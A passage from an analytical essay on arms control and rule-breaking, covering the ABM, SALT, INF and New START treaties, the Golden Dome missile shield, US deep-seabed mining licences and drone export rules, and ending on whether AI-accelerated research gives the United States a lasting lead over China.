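If Russia attacked first with all 1,550 warheads, the same 310 interceptors would stop about 217 and let 1,333 through. The shield is therefore of little use to a country under full attack and much more useful to one that has already destroyed most of its rival's weapons. Fourteen nuclear explosions would still kill millions of people, so a sensible president would not feel safe, but Russian planners would worry that a president in a crisis might take the risk anyway.

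Russia could respond by building more missiles. If it doubled its arsenal, 310 warheads would survive to face the 310 interceptors, and 93 would get through. Russia could instead launch 155 decoys that the United States could not tell from real warheads. The United States would then have one interceptor for each object, and about 47 real warheads would get through. A treaty limit on warheads rules out the first response, so a state that expects its rival to build a shield has a reason to refuse the limit.

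The example assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they shared a flaw, the second shot would often fail when the first did, and the shield would be much less effective. But a cautious rival has to plan for the possibility that the shield works well.

### The bargain of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

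Many American officials expected little from the missile defences that the United States gave up. American restraint is therefore weak evidence against the view that states reject limits on technologies that promise them an advantage, even though the United States was the technical leader. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until 1968, had argued that the Soviet Union could always defeat a missile defence for less than it cost to build. In 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over whether to go ahead with the Safeguard system. The United States built its one permitted site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976, after a few months of full operation. The Soviet Union kept its own site around Moscow.

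The United States did not give up multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), a technology in which it had a lead and high hopes. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the United States had begun testing them in 1968. In 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on deploying MIRVs, with inspectors to check compliance, but the Soviet side refused inspectors. The Soviet side proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still allow tests, which would have let it catch up, and the Americans refused. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

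The United States had developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that purpose, but the United States kept deploying them because they were a cheap way to cover more targets. The Soviet Union had its own by the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. American officials then began to fear for their missile silos. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

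### A treaty kept without ratification and a treaty reread

The next agreement, SALT II, limited launchers further and capped the number that could carry MIRVs. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty. The immediate cause was the invasion rather than a new weapon, though the treaty might have failed anyway, since critics had already attacked it over verification and the size of Soviet missiles. Both governments still broadly kept to its limits until 1986, even though relations were at their worst in twenty years.

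In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. The ABM Treaty was an obstacle to the programme because it banned even testing defences in space.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its lawyers pointed out that the treaty defined a defensive system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. They argued that the ban on testing therefore covered only the technology of 1972, and that a separate statement about systems "based on other physical principles" restricted only the deployment of lasers and similar technologies. Under the older reading, the ban covered space-based missile defences of every kind.

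Allies and senators objected, and the administration said it would follow the older reading for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating and ratification records and concluded in 1987 that the new reading was wrong. Congress then withheld money for tests that only the new reading would allow. The Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers would need at least a decade to find out whether beam weapons could work against missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived Ronald Reagan's presidency, despite his high expectations for a missile shield, partly because he had nothing to deploy and partly because Congress controlled the funding.

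Soviet expectations about SDI also affected arms negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Four months later, although SDI had not changed, Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, which made the 1987 treaty on them possible. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat the American system.

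The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991 and limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The Soviet Union declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for it to leave START.

### The American withdrawal of 2002

North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. The next year Congress made it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. In September 2000 President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, after two of three attempts to hit a target in space had failed.

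George W. Bush notified Russia on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later, as the treaty allowed. When he gave notice, the American missile defence system had hit its target in three of five tests, all under conditions that the testers had arranged in advance. The administration expected the system to stop a handful of North Korean missiles and did not claim that it could stop a Russian attack.

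Relations with Russia were unusually good. Vladimir Putin had supported the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012.

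Politics inside the United States explains much of this exit, which hostility between the treaty's members cannot explain. Bush had promised in May 2000 to build missile defences and to leave the treaty if Russia would not amend it, when the system had hit one target out of two. Many Republicans had wanted to leave the treaty for years. Maurer's account of treaties with mixed support fits this case well. Still, Reagan had wanted a missile shield just as much and stayed in the treaty. The treaty's opponents also needed a technology that seemed close enough to working to justify leaving.

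The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also led Russia to abandon START II. That treaty, signed by George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Such missiles are tempting targets because an attacker who fires two warheads at a silo can destroy ten, rather than the one carried by a single-warhead missile. The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty survive. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force.

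Russia had other reasons to abandon START II. Its parliament had delayed ratification for seven years, partly in anger at NATO's expansion and its bombing of Yugoslavia. Russia also relied on large land-based missiles with many warheads, and under the treaty it would have had to buy many new single-warhead missiles to maintain its number of warheads. The end of the ABM Treaty gave Russia a good reason to keep its multiple-warhead missiles, which were the cheapest way to overwhelm a missile shield.

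### Russia's new weapons and the end of the INF Treaty

In March 2018 Putin presented several new ways of delivering a nuclear warhead and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal of 2002. They included:

- Sarmat, a heavy missile that can carry many warheads
- Avangard, a glider that a missile releases at very high speed and that manoeuvres in flight, so a defender cannot easily predict its path
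- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone.

The United States then had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. In the example above, they would stop about 31 of the 155 surviving warheads. Russia did not need exotic weapons to get past that defence, so either it was preparing for a much larger one later or the American withdrawal was a convenient justification. There is some evidence for the first explanation, because Avangard grew out of a Soviet project from the 1980s that was a response to SDI. SDI was never built, but the Soviet project still led to a weapon thirty years later.

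These weapons also strained New START, which counted warheads on long-range ballistic missiles and bombers. Its definitions covered Avangard and Sarmat but not an underwater drone or a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended for different reasons. It had banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a land-based cruise missile about two weeks later.

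The land-based cruise missiles at issue were effective, but the technology was decades old and neither side had made a breakthrough. By now, though, other countries had such missiles too. China, which was never a party to the treaty, had built a large force of them, which worried American planners in the Pacific, and Russian officials had complained since the 2000s about missiles in countries to their south. Relations had also been bad since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, although American officials dated the first suspicious Russian tests to 2008. Missile defence played a smaller part in the quarrel. Russia claimed that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire cruise missiles, and inspectors never settled the point.

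### Golden Dome and weapons in orbit

For two decades American governments said that their national missile defence was meant to stop missiles from North Korea and perhaps Iran, and that they would rely on retaliation to deter Russia and China. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from major powers as well. The programme is now called Golden Dome.

The most disputed part of Golden Dome would be its interceptors in space. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), which models the size and cost of such a system, describes them as satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. An interceptor that hits a missile this early destroys all its warheads and decoys together. But a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and satellites in low orbit are constantly moving, so most would be over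 the wrong part of the world at launch.

If only one interceptor in a hundred were within reach, to use an invented figure, the United States would need 1,000 in orbit to have ten available against ten missiles launched together. If the enemy added ten missiles at the same place, the United States would need another 1,000, which is why the totals grow so quickly. None of the Golden Dome network exists yet, but it could need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

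The United States is already spending on other parts of the system. The Space Development Agency agreed to buy 36 tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, July 2026). In August the general in charge said that the programme had committed 90% of its funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). However, the programme may not survive its expected price of $1 trillion, partisan disputes and the president's personal association with it (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

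The United States also has another kind of weapon in orbit. On 14 September 2026 the secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced "on-orbit space control weapons", which the U.S. Space Force confirmed in *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). Meink said they were already deployed but gave no details of their type (Stassis, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026). "Space control" usually means protecting one's own satellites and interfering with an enemy's, so these are probably not Golden Dome interceptors. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied the next day that space "must be free of any weapon" (PTI, *Russia Calls For Space To Remain Free Of Weapons*, 2026).

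No treaty forbids these weapons unless they are weapons of mass destruction, because the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The ABM Treaty would have banned the interceptors and tests of them.

### The end of New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. The treaty's preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are connected, but the treaty put almost no limits on missile defence.

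The treaty lost its hold in stages:

- March 2020: the two countries stopped inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic.
- February 2021: they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed.
- November 2022: Russia put off a meeting about resuming inspections.
- February 2023: Putin suspended Russia's participation but said that it would keep to the numerical limits.
- September 2025: Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance, for example by expanding missile defence.
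- 5 February 2026: the treaty expired. The United States had not formally answered the offer, and Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound.

The last figures that the two sides exchanged, for September 2022, gave Russia 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420.

Press reports in February described an informal deal to respect New START's limits for six months. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out that such a deal would have no inspections and no agreed definitions, so either side could do what it liked. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they have room for. The United States had also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines, apparently in a way it could reverse. Either side could therefore exceed the old limits quickly, since a navy can load more warheads when a submarine returns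 to port.

American officials denied any such deal, but neither country has visibly deployed more warheads, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026), on the campaigning news site Antiwar.com. This is weak evidence of restraint, because extra warheads inside a missile are hard to detect without inspectors.

### Ukraine, China and the shield

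Russia suspended New START almost two years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so Golden Dome cannot have caused the suspension. The war in Ukraine explains it better. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base in December 2022, and Putin complained that the West was asking to inspect such bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. His complaint is an example of the transparency–security trade-off, but only the war made inspections that Russia had accepted for nine years look dangerous.

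China's growing arsenal is the other main cause. The Pentagon put the number of Chinese warheads in the low 200s in 2020. It now estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). American officials dislike the idea of another treaty with Russia alone because it would restrict the United States while China's arsenal grew. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

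Missile defence may be part of the reason for China's build-up. If a first strike left a tenth of 200 Chinese warheads, the 44 American interceptors could fire twice at each of the 20 survivors, and about two would get through. If it left a tenth of 600, the same interceptors would stop about 31 of the 60 survivors, and 29 would get through. These figures assume that every warhead could reach the United States and that each interceptor works 70% of the time. A modest shield therefore matters more to China than to Russia, which has a larger arsenal. But China could also want more weapons for prestige, or to discourage American intervention over Taiwan, so its build-up is only partial evidence of technology's role.

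| Break | Did the technology work? | Who expected it to work? | Had relations soured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II not ratified, 1980 | No new weapon involved | – | Yes, over Afghanistan |
| ABM Treaty reinterpreted, 1985 | No | Reagan, but not many scientists | Yes, though they were about to improve |
| ABM Treaty ended, 2002 | In some tests | Bush, against a few missiles | No |
| START II abandoned, 2002 | As above | Russia feared a larger shield later | Slightly |
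| INF Treaty ended, 2019 | Yes, for decades | Everyone | Yes, since 2014 |
| New START suspended, 2023 | No new weapon involved | – | Yes, over Ukraine |
| New START expired without a successor, 2026 | Orbital interceptors do not exist | Trump, and Russia plans for it | Yes |

No government has left one of these treaties because a new weapon had been shown to work. The ABM Treaty is the best case for technology as a cause, but even there Bush made his promise before most of the tests. Poor relations explain the timing of most of the other breaks, but not why the United States and Russia could replace START I with New START in 2010, after Russia's war with Georgia, and have failed to replace New START. Two obstacles have grown since 2010. The United States now plans a missile shield against Russia itself, and China is no longer a minor nuclear power. Better relations would make talks easier,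 but negotiators would still have to deal with both obstacles.

### From Moscow's complaint to Shenzhen

On 28 September 2026 Peskov said that talks with the United States should have resumed "yesterday" and would need long, careful work by experts. The dispute over Ukraine had prevented any real improvement in relations, according to AsiaOne's *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026). Peskov added that, as far as Moscow knew, China still refused to join. Trump had been more hopeful in May, saying that Xi Jinping had responded very positively to the idea of capping all three arsenals. At their own summit that month, Xi and Putin condemned American nuclear policy as irresponsible, Gulf Today (2026) reported.

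The three presidents met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda*, Reuters, 2026). The Chinese government published the text they agreed, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

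The declaration sets no limits and no date for talks, and it does not mention missile defence, weapons in orbit or Ukraine. It also does not promise to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, which Trump had spoken of doing at the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting* (2026) said the leaders appeared to achieve little. Still, China's agreement to a three-way dialogue is a change from the refusal that Peskov described in September. A dialogue on risks may produce confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as hotlines that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. China can accept these without freezing its arsenal at a fraction of the size of the American and Russian ones.

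The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He allowed that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He also said it would be rash to reduce questions of stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

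## Seabed mining and drone exports

The treaties on warships, atomic bombs and missiles came under strain when governments hoped for a military advantage or feared a rival's. Governments also bend rules for oil, metals and export sales. The United States has done so several times since 1945, and the position it took the first time became international law.

### Oil under the continental shelf

In 1945 most states controlled the seabed only under a narrow belt of coastal water, usually three nautical miles wide. Oil companies had a platform a little over a mile off Louisiana, in about four metres of water, but nobody had yet drilled out of sight of land. The American government nevertheless declared on 28 September, in *Proclamation No. 2667* (1945), that "modern technological progress" had made the oil and minerals further out usable, or soon would.

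President Truman (1945) claimed for the United States the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed around a continent, but left the water above it open to all ships. He argued that the shelf extends the land, that an oil field on the coast often continues under the sea, and that a country must, for its own protection, watch what others do off its shores. Two years later, a company struck oil from a platform out of sight of the Louisiana coast.

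*Truman proclamations* (Dunlap, 2021) describes this as the first such claim by a coastal state and the start of a chain reaction. Mexico followed within weeks and Argentina in 1946. Chile and Peru have very little continental shelf, so in 1947 they claimed the sea itself, including the fish, out to 200 nautical miles.

Lawyers soon turned the claims into general rules. In 1951 the United Nations' International Law Commission published draft articles that accepted Truman's idea, though they set no definite outer limit, as the American Branch of the International Law Association (1952) noted. A 1958 convention gave each coastal state rights over the shelf to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that to any depth at which it could exploit the resources. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that a coastal state has these rights without having to claim them, and traced the law back to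 Truman's proclamation.

The claim succeeded because almost every country with a coast could gain by copying it. The main losers were landlocked states, which could not drill at sea anyway. But the United States could not control how others used its precedent. It protested against other countries' 200-mile claims, and Ecuador and Peru seized American tuna boats for decades. In 1983 the United States proclaimed its own 200-mile economic zone.

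### The common heritage

Under the 1958 definition, a state's continental shelf reached as far down as anyone could exploit it, so better machines would extend national territory, perhaps until coastal states had divided up the whole ocean floor. This began to seem possible in the 1960s. The deep Pacific floor is strewn with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The crew of HMS *Challenger* found them in 1873, and in 1965 the American engineer John Mero forecast that companies could soon mine them at a profit.

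Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, used Mero's estimates in a 1967 speech asking states to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention adopted the idea. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), no state may claim sovereignty over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and states must fairly share the economic benefits of mining it. The convention created an International Seabed Authority to control mining there and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise.

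The convention's mining rules put off the countries that had the technology. A company that wanted a site had to survey an area big enough for two mines and hand half of it to the Authority, for the Enterprise or for developing countries. It also had to sell its technology to the Enterprise on request. The convention capped production to protect mines on land, and three-quarters of the members could later change the mining rules for everyone. President Reagan refused to sign, although he accepted most of the convention's other rules. In 1980, Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets American companies apply to their own government for rights to mine in international waters.

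By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen, commercial mining seemed a long way off, and few industrial countries had joined the convention. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules. They dropped the production caps and the compulsory sale of technology, required the Enterprise to start through joint ventures, and reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which has never voted on this one. The revision supports the view that states can repair a regime by renegotiating it, although agreement was easier in this case because nobody expected to make money from the seabed soon, so states gave up little by making concessions.

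### The order of April 2025

The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished its rules for mining. Under the 1994 agreement, a member can set a two-year deadline for the rules, after which the council must consider an application even if they are incomplete. Nauru did so in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in 2023, and in March 2025 the company announced that it would apply to the United States instead. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that any unilateral action "would constitute a violation of international law".

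Four weeks later President Trump took the company's side. In *Executive Order 14285* (White House, 2025), he told officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. He cited the economy, "military preparedness" and China's growing influence over seabed minerals. China has more exploration contracts with the Authority than any other country. Trump also asked for a study of whether states could share the benefits of such mining, so he did not reject the common-heritage idea entirely.

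Applications followed quickly. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Mexico and Hawaii, is the richest known nodule field. Companies have obtained or applied for American rights to about half as much seabed there as the Authority has designated for mining, according to Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026). Some of these claims overlap with one another, with sites the Authority has contracted out, or with areas it holds for developing countries, according to a version of the same analysis in The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

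In 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, certified The Metals Company's request to explore, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued in September, complaining that the agency had published none of the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant too. Certification is only a step towards a licence. The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its permit to mine (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

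### The Authority's weak hand

The Authority cannot punish the United States, which never joined, but it has contracts with two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining. The Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether they had broken their obligations, and expected a full report in July 2026 (JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*). Both subsidiaries sued. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the suits as the first contested cases before the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

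On 18 July the chamber issued temporary orders without deciding who was right. According to the campaign group Greenpeace (2026), the judges told the Authority to keep the inquiry separate from its decisions on extending contracts and to follow due process in both. Many council members also thought the two procedures should be kept separate, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. That month the council extended NORI's contract because the company had met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay. The Authority therefore renewed a subsidiary's exclusive rights while investigating whether its parent company was trying to bypass the Authority.

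Keeping the contract made some sense, because cancelling it would have removed one of the Authority's few means of influencing the company and given the company less reason to stay. The members also have some influence through the company's suppliers. Allseas, which is to provide the mining equipment, is a Swiss-Dutch firm, and both countries have joined the convention. A legal opinion commissioned by Greenpeace concludes that Allseas's part in the project is unlawful.

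International law may still apply to mining that the United States licenses outside the Authority. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm before mining are part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. Mining stirs up sediment that drifts beyond the licensed area. Under this argument, the United States could still license mines, but it could be responsible for the damage.

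Members of the International Seabed Authority disagree about whether to mine at all. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, while others complained about the delay. All reaffirmed that only the Authority could regulate mining in international waters. Talks on the mining rules will continue into 2027, and the Authority has authorised no mining (Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026)). Waiting for better science may be right for the environment, but it gives impatient companies a reason to apply to the US government for permission.

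### A prize that keeps receding

For sixty years, companies have expected to mine the deep seabed, but nobody has yet done so commercially. The best-known mining ship of the 1970s, the *Glomar Explorer*, was a cover for a CIA operation to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A genuine mining consortium lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules in 1978, and The Metals Company lifted about 3,000 tonnes in a 2022 trial.

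Market evidence is mixed on whether seabed mining will be profitable this time. The Metals Company's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced the date for a permit decision. But Indonesia now produces nickel cheaply, and many electric cars use batteries without nickel or cobalt. China also dominates the refining of cobalt and manganese, so American ore would not end dependence on China unless someone built refineries elsewhere. The Authority's own contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned. They blame the missing rules, but doubts about profit could also explain the low spending.

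The Authority has no jurisdiction over the seabed in American waters, which falls under the national rights that grew out of Truman's claim. At a lease sale there in November, near American Samoa, a private company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The price may partly reflect legal risk. The administration held the sale despite a federal judge's ruling, and on 30 November a judge found that its plans for another sale, near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, violated the Endangered Species Act (Mulkey (2026), in *How the courts could still sink Trump's deep-sea mining plans*).

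A mining site can be worth claiming even if it will probably never make money. In an invented example, a licence costs a company $10 million, and its site has a 5% chance of becoming profitable, in which case it would be worth $2 billion. The licence's expected value is 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, ten times its price. If half the world's buyers refused the metal and the site lost half its value, the licence would still be worth $50 million. The company can ignore any damage to the Authority, because governments bear it. Governments usually have to pay to develop a new weapon, but they can start building a mining industry by issuing licences. A government can therefore unsettle a regime for a technology that will probably disappoint.

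### Drones under a missile rule

Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia but not China. It is an understanding about export policy rather than a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties.

Members apply the strictest rules, Category I, to rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance suited compact theatres of war such as Korea. Members also have to consider whether a craft could carry more over a shorter distance, so a maker can't escape the rules by fitting a smaller payload. Members agree to a "strong presumption" against exporting anything in Category I and may approve such sales only rarely. They may not export factories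 that make these systems at all. Category II covers less capable systems, which members judge case by case.

The Missile Technology Control Regime covers drones because an unmanned aircraft can be used as a cruise missile. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kilograms, falls in Category I even though it is designed to return from its missions. Crewed fighter jets can carry far more, but the regime does not cover them.

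China sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 282 Chinese combat drones delivered to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, compared with 12 American ones, all for Britain and France. American manufacturers argued that the Missile Technology Control Regime was causing them to lose the market to China, which did not belong to it.

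That was only partly true. American policy went further than the regime required. In 2014 the United States refused to sell Jordan the Predator XP, an unarmed drone that its maker had designed to stay out of Category I, and Jordan bought armed Chinese drones instead. Many Chinese models were also small. The Wing Loong II carries about 480 kilograms, just under the Category I threshold, although the rule on trading range for payload might still have put it in that category. Turkey, a member of the regime, sold its much smaller TB2 around the world without breaking the rules.

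The lost sales were not worth much either. Chinese armed drones reportedly cost $1 million to $4 million each, so 282 of them would have brought in at most about $1.1 billion over ten years. By comparison, in 2024 the United States approved a sale of 31 large drones to India, with weapons and equipment, for up to $3.99 billion. Influence may have mattered more than revenue, because a country that buys drones also relies on the seller for training, spare parts and software.

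### Two rereadings

The United States first asked the regime's other members to move slower drones out of Category I, but changes need consensus, and more than two years of talks did not produce it. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, although the other members had not adopted this test. Speed was a sensible way to tell drones from cruise missiles, since the Reaper flies at under 500 kilometres an hour and a typical cruise missile at almost 900.

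The new reading did not lead to many sales. The administration approved up to 18 large drones for the United Arab Emirates that November, but the deal stalled. In January 2025 President Biden loosened the policy further for trusted partners, allowing officials to consider some Category I exports case by case. The Trump administration went further in September 2025, saying it would review exports of large drones as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. The presumption against exporting large drones therefore has almost no effect on American decisions, although the regime's text still groups the Reaper with long-range missiles.

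The regime still restrains exports of ballistic missiles, and a better definition of drones was probably overdue. But other members may follow the American precedent. Russia, for example, could invent its own test for a cruise missile it wanted to sell, and the United States would find it harder to object.

### If everyone did the same

Truman's claim became law because other coastal states could copy it without taking American oil. American licences for the deep seabed are harder to copy because another government could issue rights to the same nodules, and claims in the Pacific already overlap. A mining company needs other states to respect its title, or at least buyers who will accept a disputed one. Most governments also belong to the Authority, whereas no organisation had charge of the seabed in 1945. The 2025 order is therefore less likely to become general law than the 1945 proclamation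 was, unless other industrial countries agree to recognise one another's licences, as several did in the 1980s.

Verification mattered little in any of these disputes, because a mining ship stays over its site for months and buyers of large drones usually display them publicly. Politics explains the timing of the seabed dispute better than technology does. Mining machines hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, but the United States had a new president and was increasingly worried about depending on China. However, the mining company had announced its plan before the order, and had been waiting years for the Authority's rules.

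The motive was not purely economic in any of these cases. Truman mentioned self-protection, Trump's order links nodules to defence, and drones are weapons as well as exports. Truman's claim to the continental shelf comes closest, because it was mainly about oil. The United States was then the leading state and expected to gain from a new technology, as the advantage view would predict. In the later disputes it worried about losing ground to China, which fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that states in decline are more likely to leave international organisations.

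## Whether AI gives a lasting strategic advantage

More than a billion people already use AI, while deep-sea mining has yet to make a profit. American officials speak openly of winning an AI race. A lead would give a lasting strategic advantage only if the leader could turn it into military or economic power before rivals caught up. By late 2026 the United States was clearly ahead of China, by months in its models and by years in its computing capacity.

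### Research that speeds itself up

Unlike battleships, AI models now do part of the work of designing their successors. The laboratory with the best models may therefore improve them faster than its rivals can improve theirs, and extend its lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this effect. METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, using internal performance data, computing use, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

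In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

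These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other laboratories' models. Many of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers.

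Even an exact figure for one laboratory would not show that its lead over China is growing. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is eight months behind at the old pace.

- If only the leader works 1.7 times as fast, then after a year the gap is 8 + 0.7 × 12 = 16.4 months of old-pace progress.
- If both work 1.7 times as fast, the gap is still worth eight months of old-pace progress, but the follower now covers it in 8 ÷ 1.7 = 4.7 months.
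- If the follower steals the leader's model, the gap disappears.

Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces researchers, and maybe the model itself.

### Computing capacity

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, because a thief can copy a model overnight but not a data centre. Parrack estimates the American lead in compute at about nine to one. The writer Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

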